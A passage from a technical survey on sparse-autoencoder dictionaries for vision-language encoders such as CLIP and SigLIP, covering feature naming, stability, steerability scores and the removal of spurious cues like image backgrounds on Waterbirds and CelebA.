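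TopK avoids the shrinkage by keeping the $K$ largest scores for each image and zeroing the rest. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so a crowded scene can use more features than a plain one. (After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the ranking, so that an image's features don't depend on the rest of the batch.) JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. For two images whose scores on four features are 5, 4, 3, 0.5 and 2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, the rules give:

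| Rule | Crowded photograph | Plain photograph |
|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda = 1$, directions at right angles | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $K = 2$ | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

A Matryoshka autoencoder changes the loss by reconstructing the activation several times, say from the first 256 features, then the first 512, then all of them, and averaging the errors. The first group has to reconstruct the activation passably by itself, which pushes broad concepts into it and leaves the details to later groups. Matching pursuit replaces the one-step encoder with a loop that picks the direction closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder.

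Some features stop firing during training and don't recover on their own. To revive them, TopK sparse autoencoders often add a loss term that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

### How a feature gets a name

At this point a feature has only an index, such as 2174. The most common way to name it is to look at the images on which its coefficient is largest. If they all show branches, researchers call it the "branches" feature.

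The second way uses the text encoder. If the dictionary was trained on final embeddings, $d_k$ can be compared with the text embeddings of a vocabulary and given the word with the highest cosine. The modality gap affects this step too, so the text embeddings need centring first. Features from SigLIP's patch tokens have no text embeddings to compare with, but they can be matched to words through images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) reviews several tools for this. In one of them, CLIP-Dissect, the user supplies a list of words, CLIP scores a set of images against each word, and the feature gets the word whose scores best follow its activations on those images.

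Either kind of name can be wrong. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), the four top images for the CLIP feature that best matched the label "sports ball" all came from tennis, and one showed no ball. Turning this feature off to remove balls might also remove tennis courts. Even an accurate name doesn't guarantee that changing the feature will change the encoder's output.

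### Dictionaries for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on the final embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a vision-language model that learns by predicting the next piece of its input. For each model they used 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They compared methods by the number of active features per embedding and by the share of the variance that the reconstruction captures:

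$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average embedding. With the same number of active features, the sparse autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings of all four models better than an older method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. BatchTopK did slightly better than TopK and JumpReLU, so Papadimitriou and colleagues used it from then on.

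To find out which features recur, they trained five dictionaries of 4,096 features on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

$$\text{stability} = \max_\pi\ \frac{1}{4096}\sum_k d_k \cdot d'_{\pi(k)}$$

Average stability across all 4,096 features was only 0.16. But the 512 features with the highest energy (average coefficient) held about 99% of the total energy, and their stability was 0.92. For the overall average to be 0.16, the other 3,584 must average about 0.05, which means they have almost nothing in common from one run to the next.

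The stable features included "red" and "two women", while "yaks" and "valentines day hearts" were among the rare ones. This is a problem for steering because the concept to be edited is often rare. A watermark that appears in one image in ten thousand, for example, may get a different direction in every run, or none. Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the seed test only on SigLIP 2. They also varied the ratio of images to texts in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5, and the high-energy features stayed much the same.

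The most surprising result concerned images and texts. For each feature they computed the share of its energy that comes from images:

$$\text{modality score}_k = \frac{E_{\text{img}}[a_k]}{E_{\text{img}}[a_k] + E_{\text{txt}}[a_k]}$$

A feature for "dog" that fired equally on photographs and captions of dogs would score 0.5. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the energy belonged to features that fired only on images or only on texts. So a dictionary for SigLIP tends to have one "dog" feature for photographs and another for captions.

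Many of the high-energy features among these have directions that point from texts to images. Others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, barely separate images from texts when used as classifiers. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the difference to the sparsity rule. Suppose a feature's scores range from 0.1 to 0.4 on images and from 0.1 to 0.5 on texts, and the rule keeps only scores above 0.4. The feature then fires only on texts, even though the two ranges mostly overlap.

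The bridge score links an image feature $i$ to a text feature $j$:

$$B_{ij} = E\big[a_i^{\text{img}}\, a_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\ (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The score is an average over matching image–caption pairs, and it is high only when the two features fire on the same pairs and have similar directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, links to a cluster of text features for different descriptions of surfing. These links matter to anyone who finds a feature by its caption, because turning off a text-only "surfboard" feature has no effect on a photograph, where its coefficient is already zero. One has to follow the link to the image feature and turn that off instead.

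### Requiring equal energy in images and text

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces much of this split. They start from the assumption that a concept shared by images and texts should have the same average squared coefficient in both:

$$E_{\text{img}}[a_k^2] = E_{\text{txt}}[a_k^2]$$

They did not impose this equation directly. Instead they took a matching-pursuit autoencoder and added a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar coefficients:

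$$-\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{img}} \cdot a_i^{\text{txt}}, \qquad \beta \approx 10^{-4}$$

Here $a_i$ is the whole list of coefficients for item $i$, rescaled to length one. This is stricter than requiring equal energy, which a feature could satisfy by firing on photographs of dogs and equally strongly on captions about trains. It also requires image–caption pairs, but not concept labels.

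Rewarding an autoencoder for shared features could make it produce them where none exist, so Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data whose true directions they knew. When images and texts shared directions, the fraction of feature activity matched correctly rose from 0.29 with the ordinary autoencoder to 0.52 with the new one. When the directions differed between images and texts, both autoencoders reached about 0.82, so the reward did not make the matching worse.

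Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both versions on a million web embeddings from each of six models. On SigLIP, $R^2$ hardly changed (0.788 to 0.784). The ratio of image-caption alignment due to shared features to that due to single-modality features rose from 1.4 to 2.2 on SigLIP and from 0.7 to 1.5 on SigLIP 2. They describe the gain as more than tenfold across models, but only the smaller of their two CLIP models shows one that large (0.33 to 4.2).

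In the new dictionaries, most features fire on both images and texts, and a few very strong ones act as a constant marker for "image" or "text". This contradicts the idea of separate features joined by bridges. Both kinds of dictionary reconstruct SigLIP embeddings about equally well, so reconstruction quality can't be used to choose between them. Editing only the shared features, the refinement mentioned earlier for steering with words, made the edited embeddings more like those of real images. A score measuring how much they differ fell from 0.99 to 0.70 on SigLIP and to 0.61 on SigLIP 2.

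### Do the features match human concepts?

Klotz and colleagues checked features against existing human labels. They used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO images, which are labeled with 80 kinds of object. The dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 features and came from CLIP and DINOv2, not SigLIP.

The first test measures how well a feature's firing matches the presence of an attribute in an image. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the feature's firings that are on images with the attribute and the share of those images on which it fires. Up to three features could represent one attribute together, because a dictionary may split "striped belly" into separate features for stripes and bellies. These groups consistently scored higher than the best single feature.

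A good match can still be a coincidence of what appears together, as with balls and tennis courts. For the second test, Klotz and colleagues therefore made counterfactual pairs with an image-editing model: 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, and 2,534 in which an object disappears from a COCO scene. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features for the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one. For object removals only the second term counts. The pairs aren't perfect. A blind recheck suggested that about 10% of the bird edits that had passed the automatic filter were faulty.

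The best dictionary size depended on the test. With TopK on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply. Moderate sizes and moderate sparsity (16 to 32 active features) did best overall. All the dictionaries scored well below a logistic regression trained on the labels, so the supervised methods of the previous section recover more when a concept already has labelled images. The dictionaries also did badly on rare attributes. For example, none of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with that attribute.

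Klotz and colleagues also evaluated an autoencoder with random weights on several measures. Both of their own scores fell clearly, and the edit score was close to zero. But the monosemanticity score, a popular measure of how similar a feature's top images are, barely changed, so a high value is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned anything.

Chiaburu and colleagues included SigLIP, and trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on its patch tokens as well as those of DINOv2 and a plain vision transformer. Their test measures whether a description of a feature predicts its behaviour:

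1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image.
2. A language model reads the captions and the feature's activations for five top images, and guesses the concept.
3. Given only that guess and the captions of ten new images, half of them top images and half random, it predicts the activation in every cell.
4. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

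| SigLIP dictionary | Active features per patch | $R^2$ | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | about 6,200 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

The ranges cover three image collections, and each average includes up to 200 of the most active features. Thus, the descriptions predicted the features poorly even when reconstruction was nearly perfect. Across all the models, the monosemanticity score and the new score did not correlate strongly with each other or with the standard measures.

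These numbers are not a fair test of sparse dictionaries in general. The L1 and TopK versions used several times more active features than the 768 dimensions of a SigLIP token, so they hardly count as sparse. The captions also lose visual detail, which lowers the score even for a perfectly clear feature. Still, shuffling the captions lowered the correlation from 0.35 to about zero in one setup, so the test does measure something. In a survey, scores from 16 people correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

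### Are dictionaries needed at all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) rejects the premise that neurons are too tangled to read. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons, which seem to have several unrelated functions, and now thinks they were misread. According to a report on the essay by the news site Newsroom America (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. On this view, such a neuron mostly has one function that has spread to similar cases, and researchers can study neurons directly without training a second network to untangle them.

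The vision evidence in the essay's opening summary comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014. Cammarata retrained it in its original form and with later architectural improvements, over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the improved version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The summary also names two language models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, but no contrastive encoder among the models examined. It mentions CLIP only through OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a 2021 study of CLIP's neurons that Cammarata also worked on.

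Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata also concedes that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up with technical results on language models. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the model's loss by 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

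Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, SigLIP's final embedding would still need a dictionary, because its 768 coordinates are not neurons in this sense. Inside the network, however, each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to a patch token, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If a neuron has one clear function, its vector is already a concept direction, and steering along it would need neither labels nor a dictionary. Finding out how many such neurons there are would require examining SigLIP's neurons as Cammarata examined InceptionV1's.

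## How many of an encoder's features can be steered?

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, and many may have little effect on the encoder's output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) counted the features that do have an effect by amplifying one at a time and measuring whether CLIP's output moved towards a few particular words. About one feature in nine passed this test. That figure comes from one layer of one CLIP model and depends a good deal on how the test defines success.

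### The count on CLIP

The model was CLIP ViT-B/32, a base-size vision transformer with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Joseph and colleagues trained dictionaries of 49,152 features on its activations, which is 64 times the 768 numbers in each activation. The dictionary in the count uses the original L1 penalty. For each feature, the test works as follows:

1. CLIP embeds an image and compares it with the text embeddings of 5,000 words. A softmax turns the results into a probability $P_i(w)$ for each word $w$.
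2. CLIP embeds the same image again, this time with the feature's coefficient set to 150 on every patch, whatever it was before. This gives new probabilities $\tilde P_i(w)$.
3. The steerability score sums the squared changes over the words and averages them over the images:

$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{img}}}\sum_i \sum_w \big(\tilde P_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2$$

A feature counts as steerable if $S$ is above 0.10. At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features (11%) were steerable. For about 100 of them, steering put all the probability on a single word, and the main example is a "dragon" feature. Across CLIP's deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features were steerable.

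Joseph and colleagues suggest three reasons why the rest fail. A feature may have no meaningful effect on the output. It may work only in combination with other features, so that raising it alone produces an activation unlike any CLIP normally computes. This is plausible because a patch token in their dictionaries typically had 300 to 700 active features at once. Or the vocabulary may lack the right word. One feature never settled on a single word but promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" most strongly, so it seems to have a clear meaning that none of the 5,000 words captures.

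They also steered single neurons for comparison. In a 25% sample from layer 11, neurons reached about 1% of the vocabulary (50 words) and features about 11% (550 words). The "neurons" here appear to be the 768 coordinates of the running sum that passes from layer to layer. If so, the sample contained only 192 neurons and reached one word for every 4 of them, compared with one for every 22 features. The share of steerable neurons was also about the same as the share of steerable features. But even if all 768 coordinates reached new words at the same rate, they would cover only about 200 words. The dictionary's advantage is therefore its size, which still matters to someone looking for one particular concept. The comparison doesn't test Cammarata's claim, which concerns neurons inside the network's layers.

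### What the score rewards

The squares make $S$ reward concentration. Suppose steering spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words that had almost none before. Each word then gains $1/n$, and

$$S \approx n \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

A feature scores 1 if it puts all the probability on one word, 0.5 if it splits the probability evenly between two words, and 0.1 if it splits it evenly among ten. Features that spread the probability evenly over fewer than ten words therefore pass the threshold of 0.10. A feature that gives one word 32% and scatters the rest over thousands also passes, since $0.32^2 \approx 0.10$.

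The score depends on how finely the vocabulary divides a subject. If the vocabulary contains "ship", "boat" and "vessel", a good boat feature may split its probability among them and score 0.33. If it had only "boat", the same feature could score 1.

Expanding the square shows another complication:

$$\sum_w (\tilde P - P)^2 = \sum_w \tilde P^2 + \sum_w P^2 - 2\sum_w \tilde P P$$

The first term measures how concentrated the steered output is. The second measures how concentrated the output was before steering, which has nothing to do with the feature. If CLIP originally gave "leopard" a probability of 70% and steering spreads the probability evenly over 5,000 words, the score is about 0.49. The feature passes easily, even though steering it only removed a correct answer. The score alone doesn't show how many of the 1,322 features passed partly because of this second term.

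Nor does $S$ take account of whether the promoted words are related. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores the same as one that promotes "carrot" and "parsnip". Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a second measure, the average distance of the promoted words from the mean $\mu$ of the vocabulary's text embeddings:

$$D = \sum_w \tilde P(w)\, \lVert w - \mu \rVert$$

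They report that $D$ correlates with their impression of which features are clear. But each term in $D$ involves only one word, so $D$ can't measure whether two words are close to each other. Their justification assumes that the text embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1. Then $\mu$ is close to zero, so every distance is about 1, and $D$ is about 1 for every feature. The length of the average promoted vector, $\lVert \sum_w \tilde P(w)\, w \rVert$, would work better. For two equally promoted words, this length is 0.95 if their cosine similarity is 0.8, and 0.71 if they are at right angles.

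$S$ never compares the word a feature promotes with the images that activate it, which is its most serious omission for anyone choosing features by name. A feature that fires on photographs of beaches and promotes "dragon" would get a perfect score. Such mismatches occur in language models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features that researchers would label "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate them most. Steering these features produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) compare promoted words with activating images for a larger CLIP model, and class about 19% of its features as both interpretable and steerable.

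### The limit of strong steering

Joseph and colleagues chose a coefficient of 150 because higher values changed nothing further. The reason is easiest to see in the final embedding. Adding $\alpha v$ to an image embedding $h$ and rescaling the result to length one gives

$$\frac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert} \longrightarrow v \qquad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

Very strong steering makes the embedding almost independent of the image. In the toy example with dogs and cats, adding 150 along the dog direction moves the image at (0.6, 0.8) to (0.99999, 0.005) after normalization, and a pure cat image from (0, 1) to (0.99998, 0.007). The encoder then classifies every image as a dog with almost the same probability.

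The image's influence on the output falls roughly in inverse proportion to the steering strength. Suppose $h$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and two words' cosines with the image differ by 0.1. With CLIP's scale of 100, this difference contributes 10 to the gap between their logits. After steering with $\alpha = 10$ it contributes about 1, and with $\alpha = 150$ about 0.07.

The count comes from steering inside the network, where activation vectors can be much longer than 1, so a coefficient of 150 is less extreme there. But layer 11 is the last of CLIP's twelve layers (numbering starts at 0). If the edit comes after that layer's computation, as the published list of dictionaries suggests, it affects the output only through the class token, which then goes through just normalisation and a linear projection. The same limit therefore applies. One could predict the result at full strength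 without images by putting the feature's direction through those two steps and comparing the output with the 5,000 words.

The count therefore mainly tests whether a direction points clearly at one word. At a scale of 100, a word whose cosine is 0.15 higher than every other word's gets 99.8% of the probability, while one whose cosine is 0.10 higher gets 81%. This is useful to know, but correcting a photograph usually requires a smaller change that keeps the rest of its content.

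An alternative is to measure the smallest strength that works. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines steerability this way for language models, as the lowest coefficient that produces a fixed improvement in behaviour. In an image encoder's final embedding, one can calculate the strength at which word 1 overtakes word 2:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{h \cdot (w_2 - w_1)}{v \cdot (w_1 - w_2)}$$

The formula assumes that $v$ favours word 1, which makes the denominator positive. For the toy image and the dog direction, it gives the threshold of 0.2 from earlier. The numerator depends on the image, so a feature's threshold varies between photographs. A feature that works at a low strength would be more useful than one that works only at a strength of 150, even if both score 1 on $S$.

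### The same test on SigLIP

Nobody appears to have repeated this count on SigLIP or SigLIP 2. Anyone who does will have to choose between SigLIP's softmax and sigmoid conventions, and the choice can determine whether any features pass.

Suppose a steered image has cosines of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 with three words, and the scale is 100 and the bias is −12. The bias affects only the sigmoid. The table also includes a softmax over 5,000 words, where the other 4,997 each have a cosine of −0.03.

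| Cosine | Softmax, 3 words | Softmax, 5,000 words | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 35% | 0.09% |
| 0.03 | 11% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 2% | 0.005% |

The same embedding gives a different result under each of the three scoring methods. With a softmax over three words, the top word looks like a clear success. With a softmax over 5,000 words, it would just pass the threshold, since $0.35^2 \approx 0.12$. With the sigmoid, its squared probability is less than one in a million, so the feature fails by a factor of more than 100,000.

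These numbers are close to those of real models. Bangachev and colleagues give a learned scale of about 117.8 and a bias of about −12.9 for a base-size model with 384-pixel images, which they call SigLIP 2 although they cite the first SigLIP paper. For the SigLIP model of that size and resolution, they measured an average cosine on ImageNet of 0.097 between a photograph and its correct class name, and −0.032 between a photograph and a wrong one. If the scale and bias belong to the same model, a photograph with the average correct cosine gets a match probability of only about 18%. A low sigmoid probability is therefore normal even for a correct label, and a fixed threshold borrowed from CLIP would be misleading.

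The sigmoid also changes which features get a high $S$. The $1/n$ property holds because softmax probabilities sum to 1. With a sigmoid, ten words can all reach 90%, which would give a score of about $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$, far above the score of 1 for a feature that promotes a single word perfectly. A count on SigLIP would be easiest to compare with the one on CLIP if it used a softmax over the same vocabulary and also reported the cosines.

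SigLIP also lacks a class token, so the edit would have to go into the patch tokens. Very strong steering would probably still make the image irrelevant, because if every patch token contains the same large vector, the pooled result is nearly the same for any picture, no matter how the pooling head weights the patches.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, the closest work on SigLIP 2, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edit one feature of the patch tokens at a time. To see what the feature changes, they turn the edited tokens back into a picture with a separately trained decoder. They multiply the feature's existing coefficient by a chosen factor, and only on the patches that hold at least 80% of its total activation. Patches without the feature therefore stay unchanged, whereas Joseph and colleagues forced the feature onto every patch.

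To test whether these edited pictures explain a feature, Gu and colleagues had a language model pick which of two new images activates the feature more. They used 1,000 features for each set of photographs. For SigLIP 2 and one set of bird photographs, accuracy was 61.0% when the language model was given only the images that activate the feature most, and 63.8% when it was also given the edited pictures. Guessing would give 50%. Across four sets of photographs, with or without examples of low activation, the edited pictures added 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The edits therefore reveal something about SigLIP 2's features, but the study doesn't report what share of features can be steered, and it left out features that fire often or mostly on backgrounds.

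### Local and image-wide features

Forcing a feature onto every patch treats all features alike, but some of them respond to a particular spot and others to the picture as a whole. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, separate the two with a small shift of the camera frame. They take the five images that activate a feature most and crop each one twice, with the second crop moved by one patch. The area that both crops share has identical pixels, so a feature that responds to fur should stay on the fur. They then compare the feature's activation maps $M$ and $M'$ on the shared area:

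$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5D} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}(M_m, M'_m)$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the diagonal of the shared area. The contextual dependency score (CDS) is low for local features and high for features that depend on the wider image.

In a CLIP dictionary of 24,576 features, 17,329 were local and 7,247 were image-wide. The image-wide features were mostly active on outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. These tokens tend to appear on plain background and carry information about the whole picture. In the base model, image-wide features had an average activation of 83 on outlier tokens and under 2 on other tokens. An image-wide feature can be active on a patch of sky without representing anything about the sky, so editing only the patches that show an object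 may miss that feature.

Ro and colleagues then removed each group from the patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on what was left.

| Encoder and task | All features | Image-wide removed | Local removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| CLIP L/14, ImageNet accuracy | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| CLIP L/14 at 336 pixels, ImageNet accuracy | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
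| CLIP B/16, segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| SigLIP 2 base, segmentation | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. This score depends almost entirely on the local features in both CLIP and SigLIP 2. Removing the image-wide features slightly improved classification in every CLIP model. Removing the local features worsened classification in the first two CLIP models but improved it in the third, which takes larger images. Ro and colleagues suggest that image-wide features become more useful for classification as models or images get larger. The SigLIP 2 results partly fit this, since removing local features lowered ImageNet accuracy at all three model sizes, but by less in the larger models.

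Removing the local group also takes out many more features, which may explain part of the difference. The new classifiers can adapt to whatever remains, so the results show what information the patch tokens still hold. They don't show how zero-shot answers would change. CLIP's would stay the same, because the patch tokens are edited after the last layer. SigLIP 2's could change, but Ro and colleagues used trained classifiers there too.

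## Can steering correct an encoder's mistakes?

An encoder can make mistakes because it relies on a cue that often appears with a class but doesn't define it. For example, it may label a duck a landbird because there are trees behind it. If the cue has its own direction, removing that direction might correct the mistake.

Researchers usually judge such corrections by worst-group accuracy. They split the test images by class and cue, for example into waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land, and report the accuracy of the worst group. Average accuracy can stay high even when a small group does badly. In CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, one such small group is blond men, who make up only 6% of the blond people, according to *SAGE* (2026). The main correction experiments used CLIP or OpenCLIP, and nobody appears to have repeated them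 on SigLIP.

### Zeroing the features of a misleading cue

Joseph and colleagues tried to correct CLIP ViT-B/32 on two tasks. On CelebA, CLIP has to tell men from women, and the misleading cue is blond hair. On Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds, it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is the background. The procedure treats each layer separately:

1. Split the training images into those with the cue and those without it.
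2. Select every dictionary feature whose average coefficient is higher with the cue by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$E_{\text{with}}[a_k] > E_{\text{without}}[a_k] + \tau$$

3. Set the coefficients of the selected features to zero while CLIP runs.
4. Try values of $\tau$ from 0.000001 to 1 on validation images, keep the best one, and measure accuracy on separate test images.

"Best" has two definitions. The strict one is the highest overall and worst-group accuracy together. The looser one prioritizes worst-group accuracy and allows a drop of up to 4% in the other groups.

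| | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 77.78% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Strict rule | 81.11% | 93.61% | 24.61% | 68.99% |
| Looser rule | 86.67% | 94.72% | 36.60% | 70.07% |

The edited rows show results for the layer and dictionary with the highest worst-group accuracy. (The paper's main table pairs the 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but its detailed results show that these come from two different dictionaries.) Layers 7 to 9 worked best for hair, and layers 2 and 5 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds, which fill the picture, are easier to separate before later layers mix them with everything else.

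In the first control, zeroing random features never changed CelebA's worst-group accuracy under the strict rule, and under the looser rule it stayed between 77.22% and 78.89%. In the second, applying the procedure to CLIP's own activations, without a dictionary, gave a worst-group accuracy of at most 80.56% on CelebA and changed nothing on Waterbirds.

The random control is rather weak, though. Only about 1% of the dictionary is active on a typical patch, so a random feature is already zero on almost every patch. Random features that fire as often as the selected ones would make a fairer comparison.

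### How many images changed

Joseph and colleagues don't state the group sizes, but we can work them out from the scores. Every worst-group score they report for CelebA is a whole number out of 180, and every overall score is a whole number out of 720, which fits four groups of 180. The Waterbirds worst-group scores all fit a group of 642, and the overall scores in the table fit 5,794 images, the size of the bird test set from which Waterbirds takes its pictures.

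| | Worst group before | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 140 of 180 correct | 146 | 156 |
| Waterbirds | 144 of 642 correct | 158 | 235 |

The strict gains are therefore 6 and 14 images. How likely such gains are by chance depends on how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled, which the paper doesn't report. If the CelebA edit corrected six images and spoiled none, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected eight and spoiled two, the figure would be 11%. This was also the best of 58 combinations of layer and dictionary, some of which would be expected to look good by luck.

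The other combinations provide better evidence than the best one. On CelebA, the worst-group score rose in 40 of the 58 combinations, stayed the same in 18 and never fell. All 58 use the same 180 images, so they are far from independent, but the pattern suggests a small real effect. On Waterbirds, the score rose in 5 of 36 combinations, fell in 2 and stayed the same in 29, so the strict result there is weak.

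The looser rule's gains of 16 and 91 images are harder to attribute to chance, and overall accuracy also rose. But even after the best correction, CLIP classified only 36.6% of this group correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The group presumably consists of waterbirds on land.

It is also unclear whether the CelebA edit removed only hair colour. Suppose a "lipstick" feature has a coefficient of 1 on every woman and 0.2 on every man, because it fires weakly on men's lips. Its average would be about 0.95 on blond people, 94% of whom are women, and 0.6 on everyone else if half of them are women. The difference is about 0.35, so the rule would select this feature at any threshold below that, although the feature has nothing to do with hair. Zeroing it would make CLIP's representation of everybody more male, women most of all, and could correct the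 classification of some blond men without changing how hair colour is represented.

The example images Joseph and colleagues show for the selected features have blond hair in common, which counts against this explanation. Reporting accuracy separately for each of the four groups would help settle the question, because a general shift towards "male" would lower accuracy on women. Balancing men and women before taking the averages would avoid the problem.

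### Removing backgrounds from embeddings and weights

Two other methods achieved much larger gains on Waterbirds. Both use text to identify the directions that represent backgrounds, so they don't need images labelled by background.

Zhao and colleagues edited the final embeddings of OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They found the 50 main axes of the image embeddings with a singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They then rotated these axes so that each image has a few large coefficients and many small ones, which tends to make the axes easier to interpret. To name an axis, they compared it with descriptions of the form "A {bird} with a {background} background". If the best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds, they treated the axis as a background concept, set its coefficient to zero, and computed a new embedding from the remaining coefficients.

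Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embedding from all 50 axes gave only 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the backgrounds. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was eyeglasses, accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%. Most of that gain came from rebuilding the embedding, which alone reached 74.9%.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edited the weights of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 with a method called SITH. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the tokens. Let $x$ be the weighted average of tokens that a head takes in. A singular value decomposition of the head's weights splits its output into separate terms:

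$$\text{output} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x \cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

For each term $i$, the head reads along $u_i$ and writes along $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The last four layers contain 4,096 of these terms. SITH describes each $v_i$ with five phrases from a list of 1.35 million, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the phrases relate to backgrounds or locations. If the rating is 3 or more, SITH sets $\sigma_i$ to zero.

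This changes the weights, so it isn't steering in the strict sense. But the directions $v_i$ within a head are orthogonal, so dropping one term has the same effect as projecting $v_i$ out of that head's output on every image.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen terms lowered it to 45.1%. An earlier method that removes whole heads reached 68.0%, so most of the gain doesn't require the finer decomposition.

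| Method | Encoder | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, looser rule | CLIP B/32 | 22.4% → 36.6% | 68.8% → 70.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | OpenCLIP B/32 | 38.1% → 60.7% | 84.8% → 89.6% |
| Gentile and colleagues | OpenCLIP L/14 | 47.9% → 70.6% | 73.5% → 82.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the encoders and their starting points differ, and Zhao and colleagues list a different number of images (4,795). Where the edit is made may still explain part of the difference. Joseph and colleagues changed one layer at a time, and later layers can reconstruct the background from whatever the dictionary missed. This can't happen after an edit to the final embedding, because no layers follow it.

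The classifier can also cause some of the errors. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) kept the network unchanged and rescaled its features to have equal variance in every direction before training a linear classifier on them. The rescaling alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, although training the classifier requires labels.

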